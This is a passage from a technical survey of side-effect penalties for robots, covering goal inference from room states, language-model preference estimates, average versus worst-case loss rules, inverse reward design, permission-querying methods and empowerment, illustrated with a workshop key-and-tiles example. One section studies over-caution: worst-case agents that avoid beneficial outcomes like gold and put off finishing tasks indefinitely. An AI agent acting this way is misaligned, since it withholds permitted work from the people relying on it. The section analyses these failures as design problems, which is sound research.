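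Now suppose nobody has used the key for years and the bystander will be the first to need it. The key would have stayed on its hook whether or not anyone cared about it, just as the vase in the corner would have stayed whole. The present state therefore gives RLSP no evidence about the key, and it falls back on the designer's prior. More generally, people who have never been in a room leave no trace in it, and they are also the bystanders about whom the designer has the least other information.

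Some people affect the state of a room more than others. RLSP assumes that one person, "Alice", shaped the room, but Lindner and colleagues pointed out that in any realistic setting many people act at once and limit what the others can do. If a carpenter who works there daily stacks timber in front of the first-aid cupboard, RLSP infers that Alice wanted the stack there. The estimate leaves out the colleague who would have moved the timber but could not lift it, so the robot may protect the stack.

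Helping the person with the most influence can make this worse. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) simulated an assistant that worked for one user in a space shared with a bystander. The assistant reduced the bystander's ability to act in 27% to 96% of randomly generated gridworlds, depending on its objective and abilities.

A state may also differ from what its occupants want. Lindner and colleagues gave the example of Bob, whose room is messy because he is too busy to clean it. Conversely, a state may suit people although nobody worked to bring it about. Shah and colleagues mentioned atmospheric oxygen, which people need but did not produce on purpose. RLSP would give oxygen no weight, since human action does not explain its presence.

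The method can also give misleading results when changes are already under way. The inferred reward tends to be highest at $s_0$, because the method looks for a reward that would have led Alice there. Suppose the owner began stripping the workshop floor yesterday and has removed half the tiles. A robot that assumes the owner has been working for a year will conclude that the owner wanted a half-stripped floor, and may resist the removal of the rest. A robot that assumes one day's work may instead start removing tiles itself, just as it collected the apples. Shah and colleagues were unsure whether a robot should take up inferred tasks, since it might do them instead of the task Alice gave it. They suggested separating the inferred reward into tasks and conditions to preserve, or using it to tell Alice about conflicts and ask her what she wants.

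### Why behaviour alone cannot fix goals

The vase example worked because it assumed that Alice tends to do what is good for her. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) showed how much inferring a person's goals depends on assumptions like this. They modelled a person as a reward function $R$ and a planner $p$, which turns the reward into behaviour and includes all the person's biases and mistakes. Even an observer who knows the person's policy $\pi$ perfectly cannot tell from it alone which of the pairs satisfying $p(R)=\pi$ is correct.

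Any reward function passes this test, because there is always a planner that ignores its reward and produces π regardless. At least three trivial explanations are always available:

- The person wants nothing and behaves as π by reflex.
- The person wants exactly to do whatever π does, and does it perfectly.
- The person wants the reverse of that, and always does the worst thing for their own goals.

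More observation does not help, since each explanation predicts the same behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann also drew on an earlier theorem to show how bad ignorance of the reward can be. Whatever an agent does, its shortfall from the optimum under some reward function is at least half the largest shortfall possible for any agent under any reward function.

When several explanations fit the data, scientists often prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward, and argued that this favours the trivial explanations. Any pair that fits the behaviour has to contain the information in π, and a short extra program turns π into one of the trivial pairs, so those are about as simple as a fitting pair can be. A realistic description of a person needs a much longer program because it has to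 include the size of every bias. In one experiment, for example, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. Reversing the signs of both the planner and the reward also adds almost nothing to the program, so preferring simplicity doesn't distinguish what someone wants from its opposite.

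This part of the argument depends on what counts as a reasonable programming language, because one could invent a language in which the true account is the shortest. The claim that realistic accounts are complicated is a conjecture that Armstrong and Mindermann supported with examples.

The vase example shows the effect on a designer's weights. Suppose Alice could be perverse, meaning that she reliably acts against her own interests and walks around the vase if she wants it broken. With even odds that she is sensible or perverse, five crossings leave a 48% chance that she minds the vase breaking and is sensible, a 48% chance that she wants it broken and is perverse, and a 4% chance that she is indifferent. If the designer starts with a 1% chance that Alice is perverse, that chance is still 1% after a thousand crossings, because both kinds of Alice are equally likely to leave the vase intact.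 Whether the designer concludes that she wants the vase intact or broken therefore depends on the initial assumption about which kind she is, which the crossings cannot test.

A robot that directly pursued a wrongly inferred goal, as RLSP would, might break the vase on purpose. A penalty on lost value is less vulnerable to this error because someone who wants the vase broken can still break it later. For the same reason, AUP lost little when the designers' goal was reversed. If the two kinds of Alice are equally likely, the average loss from breaking the vase falls from 2.9 to 1.4 but stays positive.

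Armstrong and Mindermann call assumptions of this kind normative, because they state what counts as acting well and an observer can't derive them from behaviour. Noisy rationality is one such assumption. If a forgetful user keeps leaving the key beside the drain, a designer who assumes noisy rationality may wrongly infer that the user doesn't mind losing it. Allowing for forgetfulness could reverse that inference, but the designer would have to decide how much forgetfulness to allow. People routinely make these judgements about each other and often agree, which Armstrong and Mindermann took as a sign that people share assumptions they didn't learn from observation alone.

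### Asking people and watching them

A designer can ask people what they want, if the designer is willing to assume that they mostly mean what they say. Krakovna and colleagues suggest learning the weights from feedback, but this is untested. *Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback* shows one way to collect feedback efficiently. People can demonstrate a task, correct the robot, criticise an action or rank several attempts, and the robot chooses the kind of feedback it expects to be most informative about which side effects to avoid.

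Surveys reach people who aren't in the room, but their samples may not match the population. *Can Large Language Models Revolutionize Survey Research?* (2026) compared respondents to an online survey after Hurricane Milton with the adult population of Florida. People with a disability made up 29.1% of the sample and 14.0% of the population, while people with high incomes made up 10.5% of the sample and 15.0% of the population. A designer who used raw answers as frequencies would give the goals of people with disabilities about twice the weight that their share of the population implies. Extra weight might be desirable if people with disabilities have more to lose from a blocked route, but the designer should add it deliberately for that reason, not because the survey happened to oversample them.

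If the bystander is present, the robot can watch. Several recent systems use language models to infer goals this way:

- *Structured LLM Reasoning for Zero-Shot Human-Robot Coordination Under Hidden Goals* (2026) has a model predict what a person would do under each candidate goal, then compares the predictions with what the person did.
- *Modeling Others' Minds as Code* (2025) has a model write short programs that might describe someone's behaviour, and reweights them by how well they fit.
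- Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues (2025), in *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration*, dropped the fixed list of goals. In cooking tasks, their robot combined what people said with what they did, and asked a question only when the answer was worth the interruption. It made significantly fewer mistakes than the methods they compared it with.

All three involve observing a person, but a short observation may reveal little about that person's goal. In *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models* (2026), a model given a single action sometimes rated every candidate goal as equally likely, and sometimes favoured the wrong ones.

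Household robots can also learn from how people have arranged their things, which is close to Shah and colleagues' idea. Ramachandruni and Chernova (2025), in *Personalized Robotic Object Rearrangement from Scene Context*, collected 432 arrangements of pantries, fridges and other storage from 72 people. Their language-model system uses a user's earlier arrangements and the current one to decide where new items should go. Its arrangements were closer to the users' own than those of earlier methods, and systems that used both kinds of arrangement did better than those that used one. This fits the vase example, where a single look at the room gave less information than a known history of crossings.

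The arrangements were also looser than the rules earlier researchers had written to imitate people. One user might put the mugs on either shelf as long as they stayed together. A goal distribution that rewards one exact arrangement would therefore penalise changes that the user would accept. *Explaining Why Things Go Where They Go* (2025) comes closer to describing people's reasons. It measures whether an item fits the space, is easy to reach, belongs with its neighbours and is where others would expect to find it. A planner that used participants' ratings produced arrangements close to their own. Reasons like these might serve as features for RLSP, although the paper did not use them that way.

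### Language models as a source of goals

A language model could supply general knowledge about what people want when the bystander has not yet arrived. That knowledge would probably include the fact that a visitor to a workshop is more likely to need the key than any particular pattern of tiles, which the general-purpose distributions did not reflect. No published experiment appears to have used a language model to set the weights in a side-effect penalty. The nearest evidence concerns the separate steps of proposing goals, listing who is affected and estimating what they want.

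Proposing a goal seems to be the easiest step. In *Enhancing Cognitive Robotics with Commonsense through LLM-Generated Preconditions and Subgoals* (2025), a robot had to fetch beer from a fridge, and the shortest plan took seven steps and left the door open. A language model generated the additional goal of closing the fridge. When the researchers added a small reward for this goal, choosing its weight themselves, the planner produced an eight-step plan that shut the door. This was a small demonstration, and almost every household shares the norm of closing the fridge.

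Listing everyone affected is harder. *An Empirical Exploration of ChatGPT's Ability to Support Problem Formulation Tasks* (2025) asked ChatGPT to identify the stakeholders of a NASA mission in 25 separate conversations. ChatGPT found about seven correct stakeholders each time, though not always the same seven. It usually named component manufacturers and partner space agencies. It named the crew and the regulators only about half the time, often left out launch operations and communication networks, and consistently missed the US government, which was paying for the mission. A designer could recover the crew by pooling the lists from many conversations, but this would not recover the government, because ChatGPT left it out every time.

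In a related task, the hurricane researchers asked a language model which groups a disaster survey was likely to under-represent. The model correctly named Hispanic respondents but did not predict the gaps for disability and income. It also ranked Black respondents as the most under-represented, although their share of the survey was within one percentage point of their share of the population. The researchers found the model more useful as a baseline, since differences between its guesses and the data showed them which groups to recruit next.

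The best evidence on estimating what people want comes from "digital twins", which are language models that answer questions as a particular person would. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) reports 19 studies with 164 outcomes, including attitudes to privacy and willingness to share misinformation. GPT-4.1 received each participant's answers to more than 500 earlier questions, and its new answers were compared with the participant's on two measures. Accuracy is 1 minus the average error as a share of the scale, and correlation measures how well the model distinguished between participants.

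| What the model was told | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Over 500 of the person's answers | 0.748 | 0.20 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.15 |
| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.08 |
| Random answers, without a model | 0.629 | 0.00 |

Almost all of the accuracy came from the model's general idea of how people answer. Newer models, including Gemini 3 Pro, did not do better overall. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) reports a similar pattern for personality questionnaires, where predictions mostly stayed close to the average person's answers, though GPT-4 was a partial exception.

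A workshop designer who knows nothing about the next visitor might need only a good general idea of what visitors want. In Peng and colleagues' study, the models' average answer to a question differed from the human average by about a third of a standard deviation, roughly the error of a survey of ten people. *Synthetic social data* (2025) argues that even small, unrepresentative human samples often gave more accurate results than generated data. A designer who can find ten people who use similar workshops therefore loses little by asking them instead of a model.

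On 154 of the 164 outcomes, the twins' answers varied less than those of the people they imitated. Weights estimated this way would probably favour common goals and understate unusual ones, such as that of the visitor who came for the mosaic. The twins were also less accurate for people with lower incomes and less education. They rated online targeting as less intrusive than the people they imitated did, and were more accepting of algorithmic hiring. A model with the same bias might underestimate how much a bystander minds being near a robot with a camera.

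*Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) cites evidence that simulated respondents lean towards Western, English-speaking and urban populations. *Do LLMs Reproduce the Age Gap in Loneliness?* (2026) cites a finding that adults over 65 were among the groups whose opinions models represented worst by default. Describing a group in the prompt helped only modestly, although that test did not include age groups. *Population Fidelity* (2026) summarises work finding that the groups models favour change arbitrarily from one model and topic to another, so a correction for one known bias may not carry over.

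These studies measure beliefs and frequencies rather than importance weights. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) comes closest to testing the weights. Models asked to decide which patient should receive a kidney differed systematically from human judges, especially when patients had dependents or differed in several ways at once. The models also rarely declined to choose, even where people would hesitate.

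*Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (2026) found that frontier models are also decisive on questions that people's stated preferences leave open. In a side-effect penalty, such an answer would put nearly all the weight on one goal. A robot whose model had settled on the mosaic would then drop the key down the drain, even though no one had said anything that ruled out needing the key.

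## Average loss against worst-case loss

Every source of weights discussed so far can mislead the robot. A designer who trusts none of them could judge each route by its largest loss under any goal instead of its average loss. That rule seems to need a list of goals but no weights.

### Four ways to combine losses

Let the loss $L_x(a)$ be the amount by which action $a$ reduces the value for goal $x$ from the baseline, with gains counted as zero. A designer can combine the losses for many goals in several ways.

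- **Average loss** is $\sum_x w_x L_x(a)$, the rule behind relative reachability.
- **Worst-case loss** is $\max_x L_x(a)$, the loss for whichever goal in the set suffers most.
- **Maximum regret** is $\max_x\big(L_x(a)-\min_{a'}L_x(a')\big)$. It compares each action with the best available action for the same goal, so damage that no action could avoid doesn't count.
- **Tail average** is the average loss among the worst-hit goals, up to a share $q$ of the total weight. In finance, where the measure is common, it is called conditional value at risk.

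Suppose the robot has to put down a stack of timber. It can leave the stack against the first-aid cupboard, which one visitor in twenty needs and then can't open. It can also leave the stack in the doorway, where it costs every visitor a tenth of the value of their goal. If each goal is worth 1, the rules give these scores:

| Rule | Against the cupboard | In the doorway |
|---|---|---|
| Average loss | 0.05 | 0.1 |
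| Worst-case loss | 1 | 0.1 |
| Maximum regret | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Tail average, worst 10% | 0.5 | 0.1 |

Blocking the cupboard is the better choice only under the average loss. It would also be better under the tail average if the designer set $q$ above one half, because the tail would then include enough unaffected visitors to lower that average.

### Where three rules put a doll

Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues tried three versions of their bonus for other agents' prospects. With $s'$ as the final state and $s_0$ as the initial one, the versions are:

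- **Expected return:** $\sum_V P(V)\,V(s')$
- **Worst-case return:** $\min_{V:\,P(V)>0} V(s')$
- **No negative change:** $\sum_V P(V)\,\min\big(V(s'),V(s_0)\big)$

In the doll example from Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues, six agents each enter by their own door, play with the doll and leave the way they came, losing a point per step. Agent 1 goes first and chooses where the others will find the doll. With the expected return, it left the doll close to the majority. With the worst-case return, it put the doll where the longest walk for any agent was as short as possible. With the third version, it left the doll where it was, because moving it would have made things worse for agent 6. An agent that considered only its own future tasks left the doll at its own door, and an agent with no bonus took it away when it left.

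The following numbers are an illustration and do not come from the paper. Six doors open onto a corridor at steps 0, 1, 3, 3, 4 and 20, and the doll lies at step 14. If the acting agent's own effort doesn't matter, the rules choose these positions:

| Rule | Doll left at step | Average walk | Longest walk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected return | 3 | 3.8 | 17 |
| Worst-case return | 10 | 8.2 | 10 |
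| No negative change | 14 | 10.8 | 14 |

The worst-case rule shortens the walk of the agent at step 20 by seven steps but more than doubles the average walk. The no-negative-change rule gives a longer average walk than the expected-return rule and a longer maximum walk than the worst-case rule. It gives no credit for improvements, so the acting agent has no reason to help the five agents at the other end. The other two rules do reward helping, which goes beyond avoiding side effects. The no-negative-change rule also permits some harm. As Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues noted, the acting agent may cause damage and then do just enough good to make up for it.

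The group suggested using the worst-case return to avoid rare disasters. The probabilities affect this return only by determining which value functions are possible, so someone with a one in a million chance of coming in has as much influence as someone who comes every day.

### The worst goal and the worst-off person

In the doll example each agent has one known goal, so the worst goal and the worst-off person are the same. They come apart when a person might want several things. For that case, Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues proposed the bonus

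$$\min_i\; \alpha_i \sum_j P(V_{ij})\,V^{(i)}_j(s')$$

which averages over the goals that person $i$ might have and then takes the lowest result among the people.

Suppose two people use the workshop. A carpenter has a 60% chance of needing the key and a 40% chance of wanting to finish a tile mosaic. An artist is equally likely to want to finish the mosaic or to read by the lamp, which neither route affects. Route A loses the key, and route B makes the mosaic impossible to finish.

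| Measure of loss | Route A | Route B |
|---|---|---|
| Carpenter's expected loss | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Artist's expected loss | 0 | 0.5 |
| Average over the two people | 0.3 | 0.45 |
| Worst-off person | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Worst goal | 1 | 1 |

The average favours route A, the worst-off person favours route B, and the worst goal gives no preference.

Moral philosophers have long disagreed about whether to favor the average or the worst-off person. The economist John Harsanyi argued that a rational person with an equal chance of being anyone in a society would choose the society with the highest average utility. The philosopher John Rawls argued in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) that people who don't know their place in society have no sound basis for such probabilities, and would therefore accept inequalities only if these benefit the least advantaged. Harsanyi replied that a person who always guarded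 against the worst outcome would turn down a much better job in another city because the flight there might crash. Rawls meant his principle only for the basic institutions of a society, so he did not have to defend it for every choice.

The designer needs a goal distribution under either position. Rawls's rule covers how to combine different people's losses, but a designer who follows it still has to estimate what each person wants. In the table, the carpenter's expected loss depends on the 60% chance of needing the key, however the designer then weighs that loss against the artist's.

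In the formula for the worst-off person, the effect of the coefficient $\alpha_i$ depends on the sign of the values. If every value is negative, as when agents lose a point per step, a larger $\alpha_i$ makes person $i$ more likely to be the minimum, so the agent protects them more. If values run from 0 to 1, a larger $\alpha_i$ has the opposite effect. For example, if two people have values of 0.5 and 0.6, and their coefficients are 10 and 1, the first person's entry becomes 5 and the agent attends only to the second. To give a person more importance, a designer would have to multiply losses instead of values.

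### Worst-case loss over every state

The natural way to avoid choosing goals is to include all of them. If the set contains an indicator goal for each of the 2,048 workshop states and γ is 1, the worst-case loss is 1 for any action that makes even one state unreachable. Route A and route B therefore both score 1, as do gluing a single tile and the combination of gluing the floor and losing the key. Like the old reversibility penalty, the rule gives small and large damage the same score. Adding more goals doesn't fix this, because it can never lower the maximum loss.

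Discounting breaks the tie, but for a poor reason. The worst-hit goal is now the nearest state that the robot has made unreachable. On route A this is the present state, zero steps away, so the loss is 1. On route B, if the glue sets around the present pattern, the nearest such state is one turned tile away, and at γ = 0.9 the loss is 0.9. The robot takes route B and protects the key. But if the robot knocks one tile over before the glue sets, the present state becomes unreachable on route B too, and both losses are 1 again.

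Maximum regret fails in the same way. If the robot must take one of the two routes, the 1,023 states that both rule out add no regret. Route A also rules out the present state, which route B keeps. Route B rules out another 1,023 states, in which the key is lost, and route A keeps all of them. So each route has a maximum regret of 1.

### Averaging the worst cases

The tail average lies between the two extremes. When every loss is either 0 or 1 and an action ruins a share $p$ of the total weight, it equals

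$$\min\Big(1,\ \frac{p}{q}\Big)$$

With equal weights on all 2,048 states, route A ruins half of them, so its average over the worst 60% is 0.5/0.6, or 0.83. Route B ruins 99.9% of them, so its average over the worst 60% is 1. The robot takes route A and loses the key, just as it did with the ordinary average. If the tail fraction $q$ is one half or less, both routes score 1.

This holds generally for all-or-nothing losses. A larger $p$ never gives a smaller tail average, so lowering $q$ can turn a preference into a tie but cannot reverse it. The tail average can reverse the ranking only when some losses are larger than others, as in the timber example, where the choice was between a severe loss for a few people and a mild loss for everyone.

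The tail average still needs weights. It equals the highest average loss an opponent could produce by changing the weights, if the opponent may multiply each weight by at most $1/q$. At $q = 0.6$, the opponent can raise the weight of the key states from 0.5 to 0.83, which is the score of route A. At $q = 1$, the opponent cannot change the weights. As $q$ approaches 0, the opponent can put all the weight on any goal that started with some, which gives the worst-case loss. A designer with a rough distribution and some idea of how wrong it might be can use $q$ to express that doubt.

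### Choosing the set instead of the weights

A shorter list makes the worst-case rule useful again. If the only goal on the list is "key available", route A scores 1 and route B scores 0. If the list also contains one tile pattern that the glue would rule out, both score 1. With the average rule, adding that pattern at a weight of 0.1 would not have changed the choice of route. The worst-case rule needs no weights, but its result then depends entirely on which goals are listed, and one trivial goal can remove the protection given to an important one.

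The scale of each goal also matters more. If the designer rates the key at 1 and the tile pattern at 0.9, route A scores 1, route B scores 0.9, and the robot protects the key. If the designer rates the pattern at 1.1 instead, the robot gives up the key. These ratings play the role that weights played in the average, and a small difference between the two highest determines which route the robot takes.

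In *Planning to Avoid Side Effects*, Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues (2022) used a short list of pairs, each consisting of an agent and a goal that the agent could achieve at the start. Their planner scores a plan by adding up the weights of the pairs that the plan makes unachievable. They noted that the weights could stand for either probability or importance.

In their main example, a robot truck drives to a factory and leaves oil on every square it crosses, and animals can't enter oily squares. A beaver may want to reach a tree or some wood, and a raccoon may want to reach a fountain. The direct route blocks all three goals. The truck can clean up to three squares, and a plan that cleans three blocks only the beaver's way to the wood. With weights of 1, the direct route scores 3 and the cleaning plan scores 1. A worst-case rule over the same list would give both plans a score of 1, so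 the truck would have no reason to clean. The worst-off-animal rule would give it a reason to clean, because if the beaver is equally likely to want the tree or the wood, cleaning halves the beaver's expected loss and removes the raccoon's.

Klassen and colleagues tested this on twelve planning problems, two of which were copies of another problem with extra objects. A standard planner blocked at least one listed goal in five of them. The goal-preserving planner blocked one goal in the truck problem and none elsewhere. However, it took between 14 and 97 seconds, compared with about half a second for the standard planner. They also tried a planner that changed as few facts about the world as possible. In one floor-tiling problem, it blocked a goal that the standard planner had left open.

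The test measured harm only to goals on the list given to the planner. Klassen and colleagues warned that a robot that preserves a chosen set of goals might disrupt the environment more than it otherwise would, and so block goals outside the set.

### The least favourable distribution

Worst-case loss has a close connection with average loss. Suppose the robot may choose its route at random, with probability $p(a)$ for action $a$. John von Neumann's minimax theorem then gives

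$$\min_p \max_x \sum_a p(a)\,L_x(a) \;=\; \max_w \min_a \sum_x w_x\,L_x(a)$$

The left-hand side is the smallest worst-case loss that the robot can guarantee. On the right-hand side, an opponent picks the weights first, and the robot then picks the action with the smallest average loss. The least favourable distribution is the choice of weights that makes this smallest average as large as possible. A robot that minimises its worst-case loss therefore also minimises its average loss for someone whose goals follow that distribution.

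Suppose a list has two goals, the key and the mosaic, each worth 1. Route A loses the key and route B loses the mosaic. A robot that always takes the same route has a worst-case loss of 1. One that chooses its route by tossing a fair coin loses each goal half the time, so its worst-case expected loss is one half. The least favourable distribution gives each goal a weight of one half, which makes the average loss one half for every choice of route.

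If the key is worth 10, the robot minimises its worst-case loss by taking route A with probability 1/11, which gives an expected loss of 10/11 under either goal. The least favourable distribution now gives the key a weight of only 1/11 and the mosaic 10/11. It favours the less valuable goal because, with more weight on the key, the robot could take route B and lower its expected loss. These weights describe the hardest case for the robot, not a belief about what bystanders want.

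The theorem depends on several conditions:

- **The robot can randomise.** Without the coin, the best worst-case loss in the first example is 1, while the best average under any weights is at most one half.
- **The goal is fixed before the coin lands.** The worst-case return of Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues takes the minimum in each final state, after the robot's route is already settled. Every final state then scores as badly as if the robot had taken that route for certain, so tossing a coin gains nothing.
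- **The sets are finite.** With infinitely many goals the two sides may still be equal, but there may be no single distribution that reaches the maximum.

Even when the conditions hold, minimising average loss does not always minimise worst-case loss. Under the least favourable distribution, always taking route A has the same average loss as tossing the coin, but twice the worst-case loss. A robot told to minimise average loss under this distribution might therefore always take route A instead of choosing the more cautious coin toss.

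For the full list of 2,048 indicator goals, any distribution over the 1,023 states that both routes rule out is least favourable. Each route then has an average loss of 1, so although the theorem holds, a robot that relied on it would have no reason to prefer either route.

### Planning for the worst plausible reward

A designer can also consider the worst case only among goals that fit some evidence. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) does this for an agent that is uncertain about its own reward function. In its example, Alice writes a reward for a robot that will cross dirt and grass to reach a target, and she tests it on maps with only those types of terrain. The robot later encounters lava, which her reward doesn't cover.

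The method treats the reward that Alice wrote as evidence about the reward she intended. It assumes that she is likely to write a reward if it produces good behaviour, by her true standards, on the maps she had in mind:

$$P(\tilde w\mid w^*)\;\propto\;\exp\big(b\;w^*\!\cdot\tilde\phi\big)$$

Here $\tilde w$ holds the weights that Alice wrote for each kind of ground, $w^*$ holds the weights she intended, and $\tilde\phi$ counts how much of each kind the robot crosses when it follows $\tilde w$ on her test maps. $b$ sets how good a designer she is. The test maps contain no lava, so its count is 0, and every possible weight on lava fits her reward equally well. The robot can therefore tell that her reward gives it a good deal of information about the weight on grass but none about the weight on lava.

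Maximising the expected reward would waste this information, since it amounts to planning with the average weights. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead drew a sample of plausible weights and chose the path with the best worst-case reward. They tried two versions, one taking the worst case over the whole path and the other taking it separately at each step. Suppose one sampled reward subtracts a point for each step on grass and another subtracts a point for each step on dirt. A path with five steps on grass and five on dirt has a worst-case reward of −5 under the first version and −10 under the second.

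The step-by-step version is more pessimistic than any single reward, but it avoided lava more reliably. The researchers thought this was because the whole-path version needs a single sampled reward that is pessimistic about every kind of ground, and a small sample may not contain one.

Moving a reward's zero point can change which option has the best worst case, but not which has the best average. Suppose going forward is worth 5 under one plausible reward and −1 under another, while staying put is worth 0 under both. Staying has the better worst case. Subtracting the value of going forward from both options under each reward changes nobody's preferences, but going forward is now worth 0 under both rewards, while staying is worth −5 under the first and 1 under the second. Going forward now has the better worst case. Maximum regret, the largest shortfall from the best option under any of the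 rewards, is 1 for going and 5 for staying whichever zero point the designer uses.

A side-effect penalty measures losses from a baseline, so its zero is fixed, whereas Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had to choose their own zero. If the initial state is set to zero, the robot stays where it is when it is very unsure. Setting the zero at the average of what the robot encountered on the test maps worked best, perhaps because those maps were so similar to the new ones.

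The experiments used grid maps with 5% lava. The method reliably kept the robot off the lava when the robot could tell the kinds of ground apart. It also worked when the robot saw only 50 noisy measurements per square and nobody had defined "lava". It did less well when a classifier first labelled each square as dirt, grass or target. The labels are not a linear function of the measurements, but the method is limited to linear rewards, so it had to find a linear reward that matched the behaviour as well as estimate the uncertainty in that reward.

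In the workshop, the robot would use this kind of inference to learn what the designer forgot, not what the bystander wants. If the designer tested the robot in an empty corridor, the weights on the key and the tiles are both unknown. The worst plausible reward penalises losing the key on route A and gluing the tiles on route B, and the robot has no reason to treat the key as more important.

### Over-caution and asking questions

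A robot that avoids everything its designer forgot to consider also avoids good things. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues gave the example of a giant pot of gold, which the robot would avoid as it would lava. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023), a later paper on the method, describes the aim as choosing actions whose reward has low variance across the plausible reward functions. The reward for reaching unexpected gold also has high variance across those functions.

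Worst-case planning can also give an agent a reason never to finish. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues add the bonus when the agent reaches a final state, so an agent that expects a large negative bonus may put off finishing. Suppose each step has a reward of −1 and γ is 0.99, so an agent that goes on forever gets a discounted total of −100. If it can finish in one step and the others' average value is −50, finishing gives a total of about −50, so the agent finishes. If it uses the worst value instead, and that is −200, finishing gives about −199, so it keeps going. The group proved that the agent always finishes under the expected-return rule if γ is 1, every step has a negative reward and some way of finishing exists. The proof relies on endless delay giving a total of minus infinity, so it also covers the worst-case rule as long as the worst value is finite.

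Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected the main remedy for excessive caution to be asking the designer follow-up questions. Zhang, Durfee and Singh (2018), in *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality*, worked out which questions to ask. In their method, mentioned earlier, an agent asks about features that its instructions don't cover and treats them as forbidden until the user says otherwise. In their example, a robot has to turn off a switch. The quickest path dirties a carpet, two others move boxes that may hold something fragile, and all the paths that avoid the carpet open a door.

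The agent first finds the features worth asking about. It plans as if it could change every unknown feature and notes which ones the best plan changes. It then forbids various combinations of those features and plans again. In the example, this leaves the carpet, the door and two boxes, and drops another box and another door that no good plan would change.

The agent may then ask one question about at most $k$ features. For each possible question, it imagines an opponent who chooses both a better question and which features are really changeable. The question's maximum regret is the most the agent could lose by asking it instead of the opponent's question, and the agent asks the question with the smallest maximum regret.

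An example with invented numbers shows why this differs from asking about the best plan. The agent can ask about two of three carpets. Compared with the known safe path, crossing carpets 1 and 2 saves 10 steps, crossing only carpet 1 saves 8, and crossing only carpet 3 saves 7.

- **Asking about 1 and 2** has a maximum regret of 7, because the user may forbid carpet 1 and allow carpet 3.
- **Asking about 1 and 3** has a maximum regret of 2, because the worst outcome is that carpets 1 and 2 are allowed and carpet 3 is not.
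- **Asking about 2 and 3** has a maximum regret of 10, because the user may allow carpets 1 and 2 and forbid carpet 3.

Zhang and colleagues described a similar case, in which an existing greedy method chose the two features that the best plan needed and missed the better question.

They compared the methods in 1,500 random 6 × 6 grids with ten carpets each. The new algorithm always matched an exhaustive search and was much faster for larger questions. The greedy method was often just as good when $k$ was small but fell behind as $k$ grew. When $k$ was close to the number of features worth asking about, even random questions did well.

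Zhang and colleagues also measured average regret, assuming a fixed probability that the user would allow each feature. Their worst-case questions beat the greedy ones except when that probability was close to 0 or 1. They did not report a comparison with questions chosen to minimise average regret, which are the natural choice for an agent that knows the probability.

The 2018 method improves on a safe plan that the agent already has. *Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints* (Zhang and colleagues, 2020) covers the case where the agent has no such plan. The agent asks about as few features as possible until it finds a safe plan or proves that none exists. In the paper's tests, the questions were nearly optimal, and choosing them took much less computation than an exact method.

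The workshop robot needs to ask the user for permission, because each route changes something it has no permission to change. Suppose it may ask about one feature, and stays outside if the answer doesn't permit a route. If the tiles count as one feature, asking about the key and asking about the tiles have the same maximum regret, since the user may forbid whichever one the robot asks about and allow the other. A designer who thinks that people rarely mind about tiles would have the robot ask about them, but that belief doesn't affect the maximum regret. If each tile counts as a separate feature, permission to change one tile is useless, because route B changes all ten. The robot then asks whether it may lose the key, and takes route A if the answer is yes.

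## Empowerment: measuring a bystander's control without naming goals

Every rule for combining losses, including the worst case, starts from a list of goals, but empowerment doesn't need one. It measures how much a person's actions can change what happens next, whatever that person wants. Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv introduced it in 2005. In *Empowerment*, Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) explain the idea with a corkscrew, which most people would rather own than not, even with no bottle to open, because it leaves them prepared. A designer could base a side-effect penalty on this idea by lowering the robot's reward for any drop in a bystander's empowerment.

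### Control as channel capacity

Empowerment treats a person's actions as messages going into a communication channel and the resulting states as the messages coming out. Let $A$ be a sequence of $n$ actions and $S_n$ the state that follows. The mutual information between them is

$$I(A;S_n)=H(S_n)-H(S_n\mid A)$$

The entropy $H(S_n)$ is the uncertainty about the final state, measured in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. $H(S_n\mid A)$ is the uncertainty that remains once we know the actions. The result depends on how the person chooses actions, so empowerment takes the largest value that any way of choosing could give:

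$$\mathfrak{E}_n(s)=\max_{p(a)} I(A;S_n\mid s)$$

Information theorists call this maximum the channel capacity. If nothing in the room is random, the actions determine the final state, so the second entropy is zero. The first entropy is largest when all reachable states are equally likely, so empowerment in this case is the base-2 logarithm of the number of states the person can reach in $n$ steps.

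Suppose a floor has two loose tiles, and at each step a person can turn one of them or do nothing. In one step they can reach three patterns, so their empowerment is log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. In two steps they can reach all four patterns, which gives 2 bits. Of the nine two-step sequences, three leave the floor as it was, and two lead to each of the other patterns. Choosing among the nine uniformly at random gives only 1.97 bits. To get 2 bits, the person could give each of the three sequences that leave the floor as it was a probability of 1/12, and each of the other six a probability of 1/8.

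These probabilities replace the goal distribution that the designer did not write down. They give equal weight to every state the person can reach within $n$ steps and none to the rest. Salge and colleagues stress that the probabilities don't predict what anyone will do, since empowerment concerns only potential influence. If some actions have random results, the weight moves towards outcomes the person can bring about reliably. For example, if one lever turns a lamp on, another turns it off and a third does either at random, the choice that maximises empowerment never uses the third lever.

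### The workshop in bits

In the workshop, suppose a bystander can turn one tile, drop the key down the drain or do nothing at each step. Eleven steps are enough to reach every state that is still possible. (The workshop figures in this section are illustrations and do not come from the papers.)

| | Reachable states | Empowerment | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 2,048 | 11 bits | |
| Route A, key lost | 1,024 | 10 bits | 1 bit |
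| Route B, tiles glued | 2 | 1 bit | 10 bits |

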